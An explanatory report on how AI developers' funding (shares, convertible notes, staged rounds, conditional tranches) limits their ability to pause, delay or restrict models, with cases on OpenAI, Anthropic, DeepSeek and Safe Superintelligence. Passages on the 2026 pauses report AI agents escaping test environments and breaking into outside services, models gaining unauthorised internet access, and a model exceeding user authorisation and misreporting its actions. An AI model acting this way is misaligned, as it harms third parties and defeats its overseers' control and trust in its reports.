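# How funding structure limits an AI developer's ability to change its safety or deployment strategy

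## What a funding structure is and which decisions it can limit

AI developers are the companies and institutes that train large AI models, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. Training and running these models takes enormous computing capacity, and many developers spend more on it than their customers pay them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, lost $39 billion in 2025, according to Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy*. Investors, lenders, a parent company or donors have to cover such losses. A developer's funding structure consists of who supplies the money, in what form, on what schedule, and with what rights attached.

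Developers also make decisions about safety, such as pausing a model's training, withholding it from release, or limiting what customers can do with it. These decisions tend to cost money, and some need another party's agreement, so funders can affect them even without trying to. The size of this effect is an open question, because developers also respond to competitors, governments and their founders' convictions.

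### Shares, loans and cash

Equity is ownership of a company, divided into shares. A shareholder has a claim on whatever is left after the company pays its debts, and usually a vote on some matters, such as who sits on the board of directors. The company never has to repay the money it raises by selling shares. Investors in young companies mostly buy preferred shares, which entitle them to be paid before holders of common shares, such as founders and employees, if the company is sold or shut down. Preferred shares often carry other rights, including vetoes over particular decisions.

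A company that takes on debt must pay interest and repay the loan on fixed dates, however business is going. Lenders get no vote, but they can attach conditions to the loan. A convertible note is a loan that later turns into shares, typically when the company next sells shares or joins a stock exchange, which lets both sides put off agreeing on a price. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, traced $8.0 billion of these notes in Amazon's accounts. Amazon had invested the money in Anthropic between 2023 and 2025, and the notes were converting into non-voting preferred shares.

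Suppose a small company has 900,000 shares and its founder owns 540,000 of them, or 60%. An investor pays $10 million for 100,000 new shares, at $100 each. The company now has 1,000,000 shares, and the investor owns 10% of them. The company's valuation, which is the share price times the number of shares, is $100 million. (Investors call this the post-money valuation because it includes the new cash. The pre-money valuation was $90 million.) The founder's 540,000 shares are now 54% of the company, and this fall in percentage is called dilution. The founder's stake is still worth $54 million, because 54% of $100 million equals 60% of $90 million. But each such sale is a funding round, and another round that sold 10% of the company would reduce the founder's stake to 48.6%, which is less than a majority.

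Real funding rounds follow the same arithmetic. The Straits Times' *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round* (2026) reports that ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines, paid €1.3 billion in 2025 for 11% of the French developer Mistral. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* cites Chinese registry records showing that new investors' joint vehicle held 17.3% of the developer DeepSeek after a round in late 2026, at a post-money valuation of about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion). Those figures imply that DeepSeek raised roughly 106 billion yuan. DeepSeek has not disclosed the amount, but earlier press reports put it at 105.5 billion.

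A company's valuation is calculated from the price investors pay for a stake in it, and that stake can be very small. Interfax-Ukraine, citing CNBC, reported in *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* that OpenAI raised $15 billion in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The new investors bought a little over 1% of the company, so the round gave OpenAI $15 billion to spend, not $1.25 trillion.

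The cash a company can spend determines its runway, the time until that cash runs out at the present rate of net spending. A small company with $10 million that takes in $0.5 million a month and spends $1.5 million has a runway of ten months. Interfax-Ukraine reported that OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, $15 billion would last about four months. This is only a rough guide, since an operating loss isn't quite the same as cash going out, and OpenAI could also draw on whatever remained of the $122 billion it had raised in March.

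A developer's headline loss can be far larger than the cash it has lost. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) attributes $94.3 billion of that to an accounting revaluation. The convertible notes Anthropic had issued became more valuable as its own valuation rose, and the accounts record that increase as a loss even though no cash left the company. The blogger thezvi quoted more useful figures in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Of the $141.1 billion Anthropic had raised by the end of June 2026, it still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments.

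Voting power need not match the amount invested, either, so the size of an investment is weak evidence of how much control came with it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, describes a class of shares that has no votes beyond those the law requires. Strategic business partners hold most of these shares. Another class gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters but no economic rights.

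### The decisions at issue

The strategic changes that funding might limit differ in when the bill arrives and in who has to agree.

- Pausing or slowing training leaves today's revenue alone, because customers go on paying for the existing models. The loss comes later, if rivals get ahead. Meanwhile the developer may owe money for chips that it no longer needs for training. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) quotes one such contract, under which Anthropic pays SpaceX's AI arm about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. A developer can switch some idle chips to serving customers, which softens the cost.
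- Delaying a finished model means going without revenue that the developer expected but has not yet earned. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that more time on the market with the best model brings a clear economic advantage, and that this is in tension, at least in theory, with giving safety researchers longer to test.
- Withdrawing a model already on sale costs revenue at once, and may break promises of service to customers.
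- Restricting a model's use, by customer or by purpose, costs revenue at a speed that depends on how people pay. Anthropic's usage-based revenue grew by $24.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and its subscription revenue by $6.5 billion, according to Anews. A customer who pays by use stops paying for a blocked use that same day. A subscriber may stay until the next renewal.
- Rewriting a safety framework (the published policy on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards) costs almost nothing on the day. A stricter framework becomes expensive if a model later crosses one of its thresholds and the safeguards aren't ready.
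- Changing legal form, for instance from a nonprofit to a company, has little direct effect on sales. It does need consent, from directors and shareholders and sometimes from public officials, as OpenAI found before it completed its own change in October 2025.

Apart from the change of legal form, a developer's management or board can usually make these decisions alone, unless it has promised an investor, lender or customer otherwise.

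### Cost, permission and motive

Funding can limit a decision because the developer cannot afford it, lacks permission to make it, or is run by people who have reasons not to want it. The small company can illustrate all three.

Suppose an AI startup has $10 million and spends a net $1 million a month. Its new model is ready, and the founder expects it to bring in another $0.5 million a month, which would make the cash last twenty months. Then the engineers find that the model gives users real help in breaking into computer systems, and that a fix will take six months. After the delay, the company has $4 million left, enough for another eight months at the lower rate of spending. The delay has shortened the runway from twenty months to fourteen, which the company can survive. If the fix takes ten months, the company runs out of cash on the day it launches the model. Nobody has forbidden a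 delay, but the company's cash limits how long it can last, however much the founder cares about safety.

Suppose instead that the company has ample cash and the founder wants to put the company under the control of a charitable foundation. The investor who bought a tenth of the shares blocks this with a previously negotiated veto over any change of legal form. The founder's 54% of the shares isn't enough to override the veto.

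In the last case, there is no veto either. The founder and forty employees plan to sell some of their shares in the spring, at a price that will depend on the company's winter sales. A safety test on the new model comes back ambiguous. Everyone responsible for interpreting the result will make more money if the model ships on time. They may judge it honestly, and shipping may be the right decision, but an outsider would find it very hard to tell. A bank balance shows whether a company could afford to wait, and a contract shows whether it was free to, but there is much less evidence of motive, and most of it is in emails and in what people say after they leave.

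A remedy for one constraint may do nothing for the others. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Israel told TIME that this gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate": shareholders would find it harder to sue directors who put safety ahead of profit, but the public has no obvious way to make directors do so. This legal form gives directors more permission to prioritize safety, but it doesn't provide cash or change what anyone's shares are worth.

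New money can also loosen one constraint while tightening another. When Anthropic listed on the stock exchange in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary over training and deployment, and said that the company's stronger finances reinforced that resolve, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The money plausibly means Anthropic can afford to take its time, but that doesn't settle whether it will want to. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, could also be right in arguing, in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that the company was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outrun safety.

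### Who pays for which developer

By late 2026 the main developers drew on different sources of capital, and several had recently changed theirs. Early that year Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI, and Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank committed $30 billion each (Nairametrics, *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation*, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI merged with his rocket company SpaceX, which raised $75 billion on the stock market in June (WGCU, *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*, 2026). DeepSeek took outside money for the first time that month. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, supplied about 20 billion of the 50 billion yuan himself, according to unnamed sources cited by Jiang (*How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, 2026).

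| Developer | Who supplies the capital | Main form |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank and other private investors | Private funding rounds |
| Anthropic | Public shareholders since November 2026; Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia | Listed shares, non-voting shares, notes and bonds |
| xAI | SpaceX, its listed parent | Parent's funds |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, its listed parent | Parent's profits |
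| Meta | Its own advertising business; public shareholders and lenders | Profits, listed shares, debt |
| DeepSeek | Its founder; Chinese industrial and financial investors since June 2026 | Private funding rounds |
| Mistral | Samsung, ASML, an EU fund and others; lenders | Private funding rounds, debt for data centres |
| Safe Superintelligence | Venture capital firms and other private investors | Private funding rounds |
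| Ai2 (Allen Institute for AI) | Philanthropy from the late Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen; public and corporate grants | Donations and grants |
| LawZero | Philanthropic donors | Donations |

Amazon and Nvidia are investors in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a comparison of the two developers provides less evidence than it might seem to about the effect of having a cloud or chip company as an investor.

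### Telling funding apart from other causes

Suppose a developer raises $10 billion in March and releases a model in May after two weeks of safety testing, down from six for its previous model. The investors may have pressed for speed, or a rival may have released a better model in April. The founders may also have always believed that the safest course was to reach the frontier first, and raised the money to do that. In that case, their belief explains both the fundraising and the shorter testing.

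It can also be hard to tell why a developer slows down. Marketplace reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would postpone its stock-market listing until it could make "confident safety decisions". Investors were also growing wary of AI in those weeks. Nairametrics reported that OpenAI cut the target for its private round from at least $30 billion to between $15 billion and $20 billion, and WGCU reported that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell more than 11% between early October and mid-November. A weak market would have given OpenAI a reason to wait even if its models had posed no new danger. Altman's explanation may be true, but the delay alone can't confirm it.

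Competition is probably the most serious alternative explanation. thezvi read Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not slow the frontier of AI by itself and wants the whole industry to do so together. On that reading, a developer with no investors would face much the same pressure. The two causes are hard to separate completely, though, because funding affects how long a developer can bear to be behind. A company with five months of cash, unlike one with three years, can't lose customers to a rival for six months. Governments can also restrict deployment without any investor asking for it. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, according to The Straits Times.

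Contract terms are the most direct evidence of a funding constraint. A clause that makes a payment depend on a release date, or lets an investor block a restructuring, shows that the constraint existed. Showing that it changed what the developer did also requires a record that the developer wanted to do something else and gave way.

When the order of events is clear, it can help show whether investors influenced a decision. If a developer shortened its testing period before it began talks with investors, their demands cannot have caused the change, although the hope of attracting them might have contributed. Closeness in time is weaker evidence, because large developers release models and raise money so often that some release will nearly always fall near a funding round by chance.

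The best evidence would come from comparing developers that face the same competition but have different funding. If competition makes developers hurry, a cash-rich subsidiary and a start-up that will soon run out of money should both hurry when a competitor launches a strong model. If shortage of money makes them hurry, the start-up should hurry more. If a founder's beliefs are the cause, the developer's behaviour should stay the same when its funding changes. Google DeepMind and Meta are useful comparisons for OpenAI and Anthropic, since they compete for many of the same customers without relying on private funding rounds. A donor-funded institute that sells no frontier model is a much less useful comparison, since it may move slowly just because it has no rivals.

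DeepSeek comes closest to a before-and-after test. It built its reputation without outside shareholders, then took on two large groups of them within about half a year. Yicai Global noted that attention had turned to whether it could deliver commercial results for them. A change in how long DeepSeek tests its models or how openly it releases them would suggest that the new funding had an effect, provided that its competitors and the rules it works under had not also changed much. If nothing changes, the result will be harder to interpret. According to one of Jiang's sources, Liang told investors that DeepSeek was interested only in making AI more intelligent. By putting in two-fifths of the first round himself, he made sure that he could hold them to that.

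## How the fundraising cycle affects the timing of a change

Investors in a young company rarely provide all the money it will need up front. They fund one stage of the work, then use the results to decide whether to fund the next and at what price. Economists call this staged financing. The company and its investors start with a goal, such as a working prototype, and the company raises enough to reach it with a few months to spare. It returns to investors before the money runs out. It can sell new shares at a higher price if it has done well, but if it has done badly, the price falls or nobody buys. In an ordinary round, neither side owes the other anything until they agree on a price, although some investors promise later payments in advance, subject to conditions.

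Funding start-ups in stages saves investors a lot of money on failures. Suppose ten start-ups each need $10 million to build a prototype and another $40 million to bring it to market. Funding all ten in full would cost $500 million. If six prototypes don't work, investors who pay in stages spend $100 million on the prototypes and $160 million on the four survivors, or $260 million in total. Founders can gain too, because they sell most of the new shares after a working prototype has raised the share price.

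Staging also lets investors monitor the company. A company's managers know more about it than its investors do, and they may spend money in ways the investors wouldn't choose. Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, argued that this problem gets worse when a company's value lies in ideas and future growth, or in assets that would be worth little to anyone else. Data from a random sample of 794 venture-backed firms supported this argument. Investors concentrated their money in early-stage and high-technology companies, where outsiders know least. They also monitored companies more often in industries with fewer tangible assets, more research spending, and higher market-to-book ratios (a company's market value relative to the value of the assets in its accounts).

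AI developers fit this description fairly well. They use enormous amounts of hardware but rent much of it, and they own mostly research and the models it produces. Gompers' results therefore suggest that investors would inspect them frequently. He studied how investors arrange their money, so his results don't show how companies respond, including whether they rush. The firms he studied were also far smaller than today's large AI developers.

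Delaying a model for safety reasons may look like poor progress when investors assess the developer. They can easily see that the model is three months late, but not that the delay prevented someone from using it to carry out a cyberattack.

### The same delay before and after a round

A hypothetical developer has $10 billion in cash and spends a net $1 billion a month. It plans to raise $20 billion at a pre-money valuation of $200 billion, which would give the new investors 20/220 of the company, or 9.1%. Then its engineers find a dangerous flaw in the next model and ask for three months to fix it. Investors had expected that model to be on sale, so they now value the company at $160 billion before the investment. The same $20 billion would then buy them 20/180 of the company, or 11.1%.

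The existing holders have given up an extra two percentage points of the company. If the delay has done no lasting damage, the company is still worth $200 billion, plus the $20 billion of new cash, so the new investors have paid $20 billion for a stake worth $24.4 billion. The existing holders bear the $4.4 billion difference, on top of any sales the company lost during the three months.

If the engineers find the flaw a week after the round closes, the dilution stays at 9.1%. The company has about $30 billion, enough for thirty months. By the time it needs more money, the model will probably have been on sale for two years, and investors will care far more about its sales than its release date. The repair takes just as long and the company loses the same sales, but the existing holders keep their $4.4 billion.

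A developer with ten months of cash can also postpone the round. It fixes the model, releases it, and approaches investors with seven months of cash left and the $200 billion valuation intact, though it risks the market falling while it waits. A developer with only $4 billion can't do this, because the delay would leave it with one month of cash, which is very little time to negotiate a round of this size. It has to raise money while the model is late, and investors who know that can push for a lower price. At a pre-money valuation of $100 billion, the dilution would be 16.7%.

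Even then, the company could raise just $3 billion of the $20 billion at the $160 billion valuation, to cover the delay, and the other $17 billion at $200 billion once the model is out. The two sales together would dilute the existing holders by 9.5%, which is not much worse than the original plan. Investors call the smaller round a bridge, and it only works if some of them believe the delay is temporary.

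The fall to $160 billion is an assumption. Real investors who fear a scandal might pay more for a company that has fixed the flaw than for one that has ignored it. But if delays usually lower valuations, developers will probably be more willing to pause just after raising money than just before.

### OpenAI's pauses and its autumn round

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 came before a funding round. On 20 July, it shut down the container service used for training after finding that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The service isolates the programs that models run. The agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services.

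OpenAI announced on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns good scores.) It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August and delayed parts of the development and release of Astra, its next flagship model, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains. Astra had proved able to find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step. Smaller training runs and work on customer-facing products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

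The September pause was broader, covering training, evaluation and tool-using work for OpenAI's most capable models. It followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model in training reached a public chatbot although OpenAI had meant it to work offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI made the pause public on 25 September and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026).

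Three days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October as a successor to its released Astra model. In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes went beyond what users had authorised or did not accurately disclose what it had done. It was more deceptive in this way than its predecessor, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

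The next day, 29 September, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. In the worked example, this is the most expensive time to slow down, and OpenAI did get less than it had asked for. Investors including Coatue Management and T. Rowe Price had paid in about $11 billion by 6 November, according to Nairametrics. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, OpenAI had raised $15 billion by 12 November, half its original target, but the $1.25 trillion valuation was still about 47% higher than in March.

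The press accounts suggest that the gap between $1.4 trillion and $1.25 trillion had causes other than the pauses. Sostav's *OpenAI привлекла первые $11 млрд*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, attributes the smaller round to public investors' growing caution about AI, the rising cost of infrastructure, and possible limits on building data centres in the United States, and does not mention the pauses.

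Anthropic is a rough comparison, because it hadn't announced a halt as broad as OpenAI's in September. Sostav reports that investors considering its share sale were discussing a valuation of $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, down from the $1.5 trillion they had expected earlier. That is a fall of 13% to 20%, against 11% for OpenAI, so investors seem to have marked down both companies at that point. But by 12 November there were reports that Anthropic might fetch $1.5 trillion or more after all, while OpenAI settled for $1.25 trillion. A penalty for pausing could explain why only Anthropic recovered, but so could OpenAI's accounts. Interfax-Ukraine reported that OpenAI's revenue had risen by about half in the third quarter, to $10 billion, but that its adjusted operating loss had still grown.

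The lower price, whatever the reason for it, diluted OpenAI's existing holders very little. If the reported valuations include the new money, investors bought 1.2% of the company for $15 billion at $1.25 trillion and would have got 1.07% at $1.4 trillion. The difference is worth about $1.6 billion. In March, when OpenAI raised $122 billion, or 14.3% of its post-money valuation, a proportionate price cut would have cost holders about $12 billion. Interfax-Ukraine described the autumn round as an interim step before a stock-market listing expected in 2027. That makes it look much like the bridge in the example, since OpenAI sold a small stake at the lower price and left the larger sale for later.

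Although the September pause came just before a funding round, OpenAI also had more time than a company usually has at that point, because its bank balance was closer to that of one that had just finished raising money. The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round* (the headline is in Singapore dollars) reports that $35 billion of the March money depended on conditions that OpenAI had yet to meet. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had said that the March deal was meant to provide "a lot of flexibility". The remaining $87 billion would cover about two years of operating losses at the third-quarter rate, and only half a year had passed. This estimate is generous, since it leaves out much of OpenAI's infrastructure spending, and the company had spoken of committing more than $1.4 trillion to infrastructure over the coming years.

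The pauses also lost OpenAI fairly few sales, because they were short and customers could keep using the models it had already released. But OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work being monitored. The extra computing for monitoring is still needed after training resumes.

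Continuing to train would also have hurt OpenAI. Its agents had attacked another company, lawmakers were asking questions, and several senior safety staff had left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more researchers would have left if OpenAI hadn't paused training. The two training pauses are therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI would respond to a danger that hadn't yet damaged its reputation.

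GPT-6.1 Astra is a better test of whether a pending funding round stops a developer from holding back a model. The model hadn't caused a public incident, and OpenAI told reporters that it wasn't the model that had got online on 20 September. OpenAI gave up an October launch because of its own test results, while it was trying to raise $30 billion. This is good evidence that a pending round doesn't always prevent such a decision. OpenAI may have sacrificed less than it seems, though, because a model that misreports its own work is also a bad product. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, acknowledged "a trade-off" in safety and alignment work, but outsiders can't tell how much revenue OpenAI gave up.

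Fundraising might have affected when the September pause ended, even if it did not affect whether the pause began. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, eleven days after it stopped, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before restarting. But OpenAI set the condition for resuming and also judged whether that condition had been met. On 22 October the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training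 after security overhaul* (2026).

There is no direct evidence that investors hurried the restart. OpenAI didn't announce it until 23 October, three weeks after it happened. If the company had been desperate to reassure the market, it would probably have announced the restart sooner, though it could have told prospective investors privately.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that same summer. Days before OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios called this "a bit of a script flip", because Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing, after the company accidentally gave them an internet connection.

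Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments while its share sale was pending. Both companies therefore stopped some work and continued the rest while preparing to go public. These preparations did not rule out a pause, but they may have influenced how much work each company stopped and how it described the decision to the public.

The harder case for Anthropic is the change it made six months earlier to its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions contained an unconditional pledge to pause if the necessary safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge and made pausing depend partly on whether Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic also raised a private funding round that month.

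Removing the unconditional pledge should make the company's shares more attractive to investors. Under the pledge, a single bad test result could stop the company's most important project for an unknown length of time, and investors can't reliably price that risk. Removing the pledge also weakens the policy when a pledge might matter most, because a company is most tempted to cut corners when its rivals are close behind.

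But a developer afraid of its rivals would drop the pledge whether or not it needed money. If Anthropic alone stops while others build the same dangerous capability, Anthropic loses its position and the public may be no safer. Competition explains the exception for close rivals better than funding does, because investors worried about interruptions would presumably have wanted the whole pledge dropped, including when Anthropic was well ahead.

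The order of events is also weak evidence, because Anthropic may have told investors about the new policy before publishing it. A record of when Anthropic began the rewrite, and whether any investor asked for it, would be far more useful.

Anthropic's later behaviour somewhat supports competition as the explanation for dropping the pledge. By the middle of 2026 it had plenty of cash, yet on thezvi's reading of its filing it still wouldn't slow down alone. If a shortage of cash had been the main reason, one might have expected Anthropic to restore the pledge once it had the money. This evidence isn't decisive, because the company was by then courting a much larger group of investors, who would have had the same reasons to dislike an unconditional pledge.

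### Safe Superintelligence

Venture investors sometimes fund a company that plans no early product. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and said that it would release nothing until it had built superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms experts in nearly every field. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes a round of about $2 billion at a valuation of $30 billion, six times the company's valuation the previous September. The company had about twenty employees at the time of the round.

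In July 2026 the chip maker Nvidia also invested in Safe Superintelligence. Neither company disclosed the amount, but a source told The Information that it was several billion dollars, according to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*. By then Safe Superintelligence had existed for two years without a product or a public demonstration, and it still wasn't promising an early launch, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026).

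The investors were still paying in stages and inspecting progress between payments. Exame reports that Nvidia agreed to the deal only after getting "rare access" to the laboratory's secret research. There were no sales figures to inspect. Delaying a product by six months for safety wouldn't make Safe Superintelligence miss a target, because it had never promised investors a launch date. But an unexplained halt in its research might alarm them as much as a late model would alarm OpenAI's investors.

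A developer's promises to its investors seem to matter at least as much as whether they are venture investors. Few founders could copy Safe Superintelligence's arrangement, though, because its investors were betting on Sutskever's record. James Cham, a venture capitalist whose firm hadn't invested, described the bet as "super-high risk". The company also hasn't had to choose publicly between releasing a finished model and holding it back, so its patience hasn't been tested as OpenAI's was in September.

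That test may be getting closer. Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026) reports that the Nvidia deal was meant to increase the laboratory's computing capacity tenfold within twelve months. Unless Nvidia's investment also covers the running costs, the laboratory will spend its money faster and have to return to investors sooner. In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that the laboratory had raised a total of $7 billion and might be about to unveil a product. If it releases one before reaching superintelligence, it may be doing so to help pay for the added computing, or Sutskever may have changed his mind about the value of releasing early.

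## Money that arrives only if conditions are met

A developer can announce an investment long before it has all the cash. Often the investor pays one part (a tranche) at once and agrees to pay the rest only if a condition is met, such as a stock-market listing or a change in the company's legal form. A developer that needs the later tranches has a financial reason to meet the condition, even if it now thinks doing so is a bad idea.

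### How a deadline changes the bargaining

Suppose an investor pays a small AI company $10 million now and promises another $20 million, for 10% of the shares, if the company replaces its unusual legal structure with an ordinary one by 31 December. Under this contract, the investor can keep its $20 million if the company misses the date. Other contracts let the investor pay less, buy at a lower price, or take back money it has already paid. The investor can also waive the condition and pay anyway. The company can't waive it, because the condition exists to protect the investor.

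An investor might agree to buy 10% of a company on condition that it completes a reorganisation by 31 December. If the state official who must approve the reorganisation asks for three more months, the investor no longer has to provide the money on 1 January. The company has enough cash to last until February, and its only other offer is $20 million for 20% of its shares. The first investor can then offer to waive the condition in return for 19%, and the company would do better to accept than to refuse. If the company is worth $200 million once it has the cash, the extra nine percentage points are worth $18 million. The investor could instead ask for a board seat or a promise to release the next model by April.

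If the company had enough cash to last until the summer, it could finish the reorganisation in March and probably sell the shares at the original price, so the investor would gain very little from the missed deadline. The investor also won't want to ask for so much that the company fails, because it could lose the $10 million it first put in.

The deadline also helps anyone else whose approval the company needs. In November, the official can ask for stronger protection of the public interest, knowing that the company might lose $20 million if it refuses.

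A funder's right to take money back is harsher on a company than a right to withhold it. If the company has spent $8 million of the first $10 million and then has to return the full $10 million, it must find $8 million elsewhere.

### OpenAI's restructuring deadlines

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, which could take investors' money but capped their returns. The cap was a hundred times the investment for the first investors and lower for later ones. Any profit above the caps belonged to the nonprofit, which also controlled the subsidiary.

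In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. According to press reports based on unnamed sources, the investors could reclaim their money or renegotiate the terms if OpenAI didn't change its structure within two years. News of a planned restructuring had come out in September, so the investors were probably holding OpenAI to a plan its managers already had. But the managers may have made that plan because they expected investors to want it.

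On 27 December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that would run the business. The nonprofit would own shares and do charitable work in fields such as health and education, but give up control. OpenAI said it needed far more capital than it had once imagined, and that investors putting in such large sums wanted conventional shares. This explanation is unusually direct evidence that funding was a motive for the planned change of legal form, because it comes from the developer itself.

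SoftBank set the second deadline when it agreed on 31 March 2025 to invest up to $40 billion. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) splits the money into $10 billion in April and up to $30 billion in December. The second payment would shrink to $10 billion if OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary had not completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of the year, or by early 2026 in certain circumstances. An economic waterfall is the order in which a company pays profits to its owners, and OpenAI's included the caps on investors' returns. Missing the deadline would have halved SoftBank's commitment, from $40 billion to $20 billion.

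This condition concerned who would receive OpenAI's profits. SoftBank's announcement does not mention ending the nonprofit's control, which OpenAI was planning at the time. OpenAI withdrew that part of its plan on 5 May 2025, but it could still meet the condition by removing the profit caps. In an annual report written after the withdrawal, SoftBank (2025) repeated that it would invest only another $10 billion if OpenAI failed to meet the condition.

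OpenAI completed its recapitalisation on 28 October 2025, about two months before the deadline. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and received about 26% of its shares. Ordinary, uncapped shares replaced the investors' capped claims. SoftBank paid the remaining $22.5 billion on 26 December, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025), and outside co-investors brought the total to $41 billion.

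The attorneys general of Delaware and California strongly influenced the decision to keep OpenAI's nonprofit in control. A state attorney general supervises charities and can sue to stop directors from diverting charitable assets to other purposes. The nonprofit is a Delaware corporation based in California, so both offices had authority over it. In May, OpenAI said it had decided to keep the nonprofit in charge after talking with both offices and hearing from civic leaders. OpenAI also faced other pressure, including a lawsuit by Elon Musk, so the attorneys general may not have been the only reason for the decision.

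In September 2025, after reports that a Californian teenager and others had died following long conversations with ChatGPT, the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI to demand better protection for young users. They connected this demand with their review of the company's restructuring. In October, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, stated that she did not object to the recapitalisation, and California's, Rob Bonta, agreed not to oppose it. Both set conditions, including that the company's directors consider only its mission when deciding safety and security questions.

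SoftBank's deadline probably strengthened the attorneys general's bargaining position. They had no money at stake and could wait until 2026, whereas a long delay might have cost OpenAI $20 billion. OpenAI could also keep the nonprofit in control without giving up any of SoftBank's money. If SoftBank had made its payment depend on ending nonprofit control, OpenAI would have had to choose between SoftBank and the attorneys general, and would have had much more reason to fight the attorneys general in court.

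The deadlines still mattered, because OpenAI's nonprofit had to negotiate under deadline when it gave up its claim to all profits above the caps in exchange for a fixed share of the company. If OpenAI becomes extraordinarily profitable, the old claim could prove to have been worth more than the new shares. But the caps were very high, and the claim would have been worth nothing if the company never reached them. The nonprofit now owns shares that it can sell.

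It's harder to say whether the deadlines made OpenAI restructure at all. OpenAI said it needed more capital than the old structure could attract, so it might well have removed the caps without any deadline. And because OpenAI finished in time, we don't know whether SoftBank would have enforced its rights. SoftBank called OpenAI its most important partner and already had billions of dollars in the company, so it had good reasons to grant an extension.

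### Amazon's $35 billion

Amazon's investment in OpenAI shows that a condition can matter little when the investor wants to pay. On 27 February 2026, the two companies announced that Amazon would invest $50 billion, starting with $15 billion and followed by $35 billion "in the coming months when certain conditions are met".

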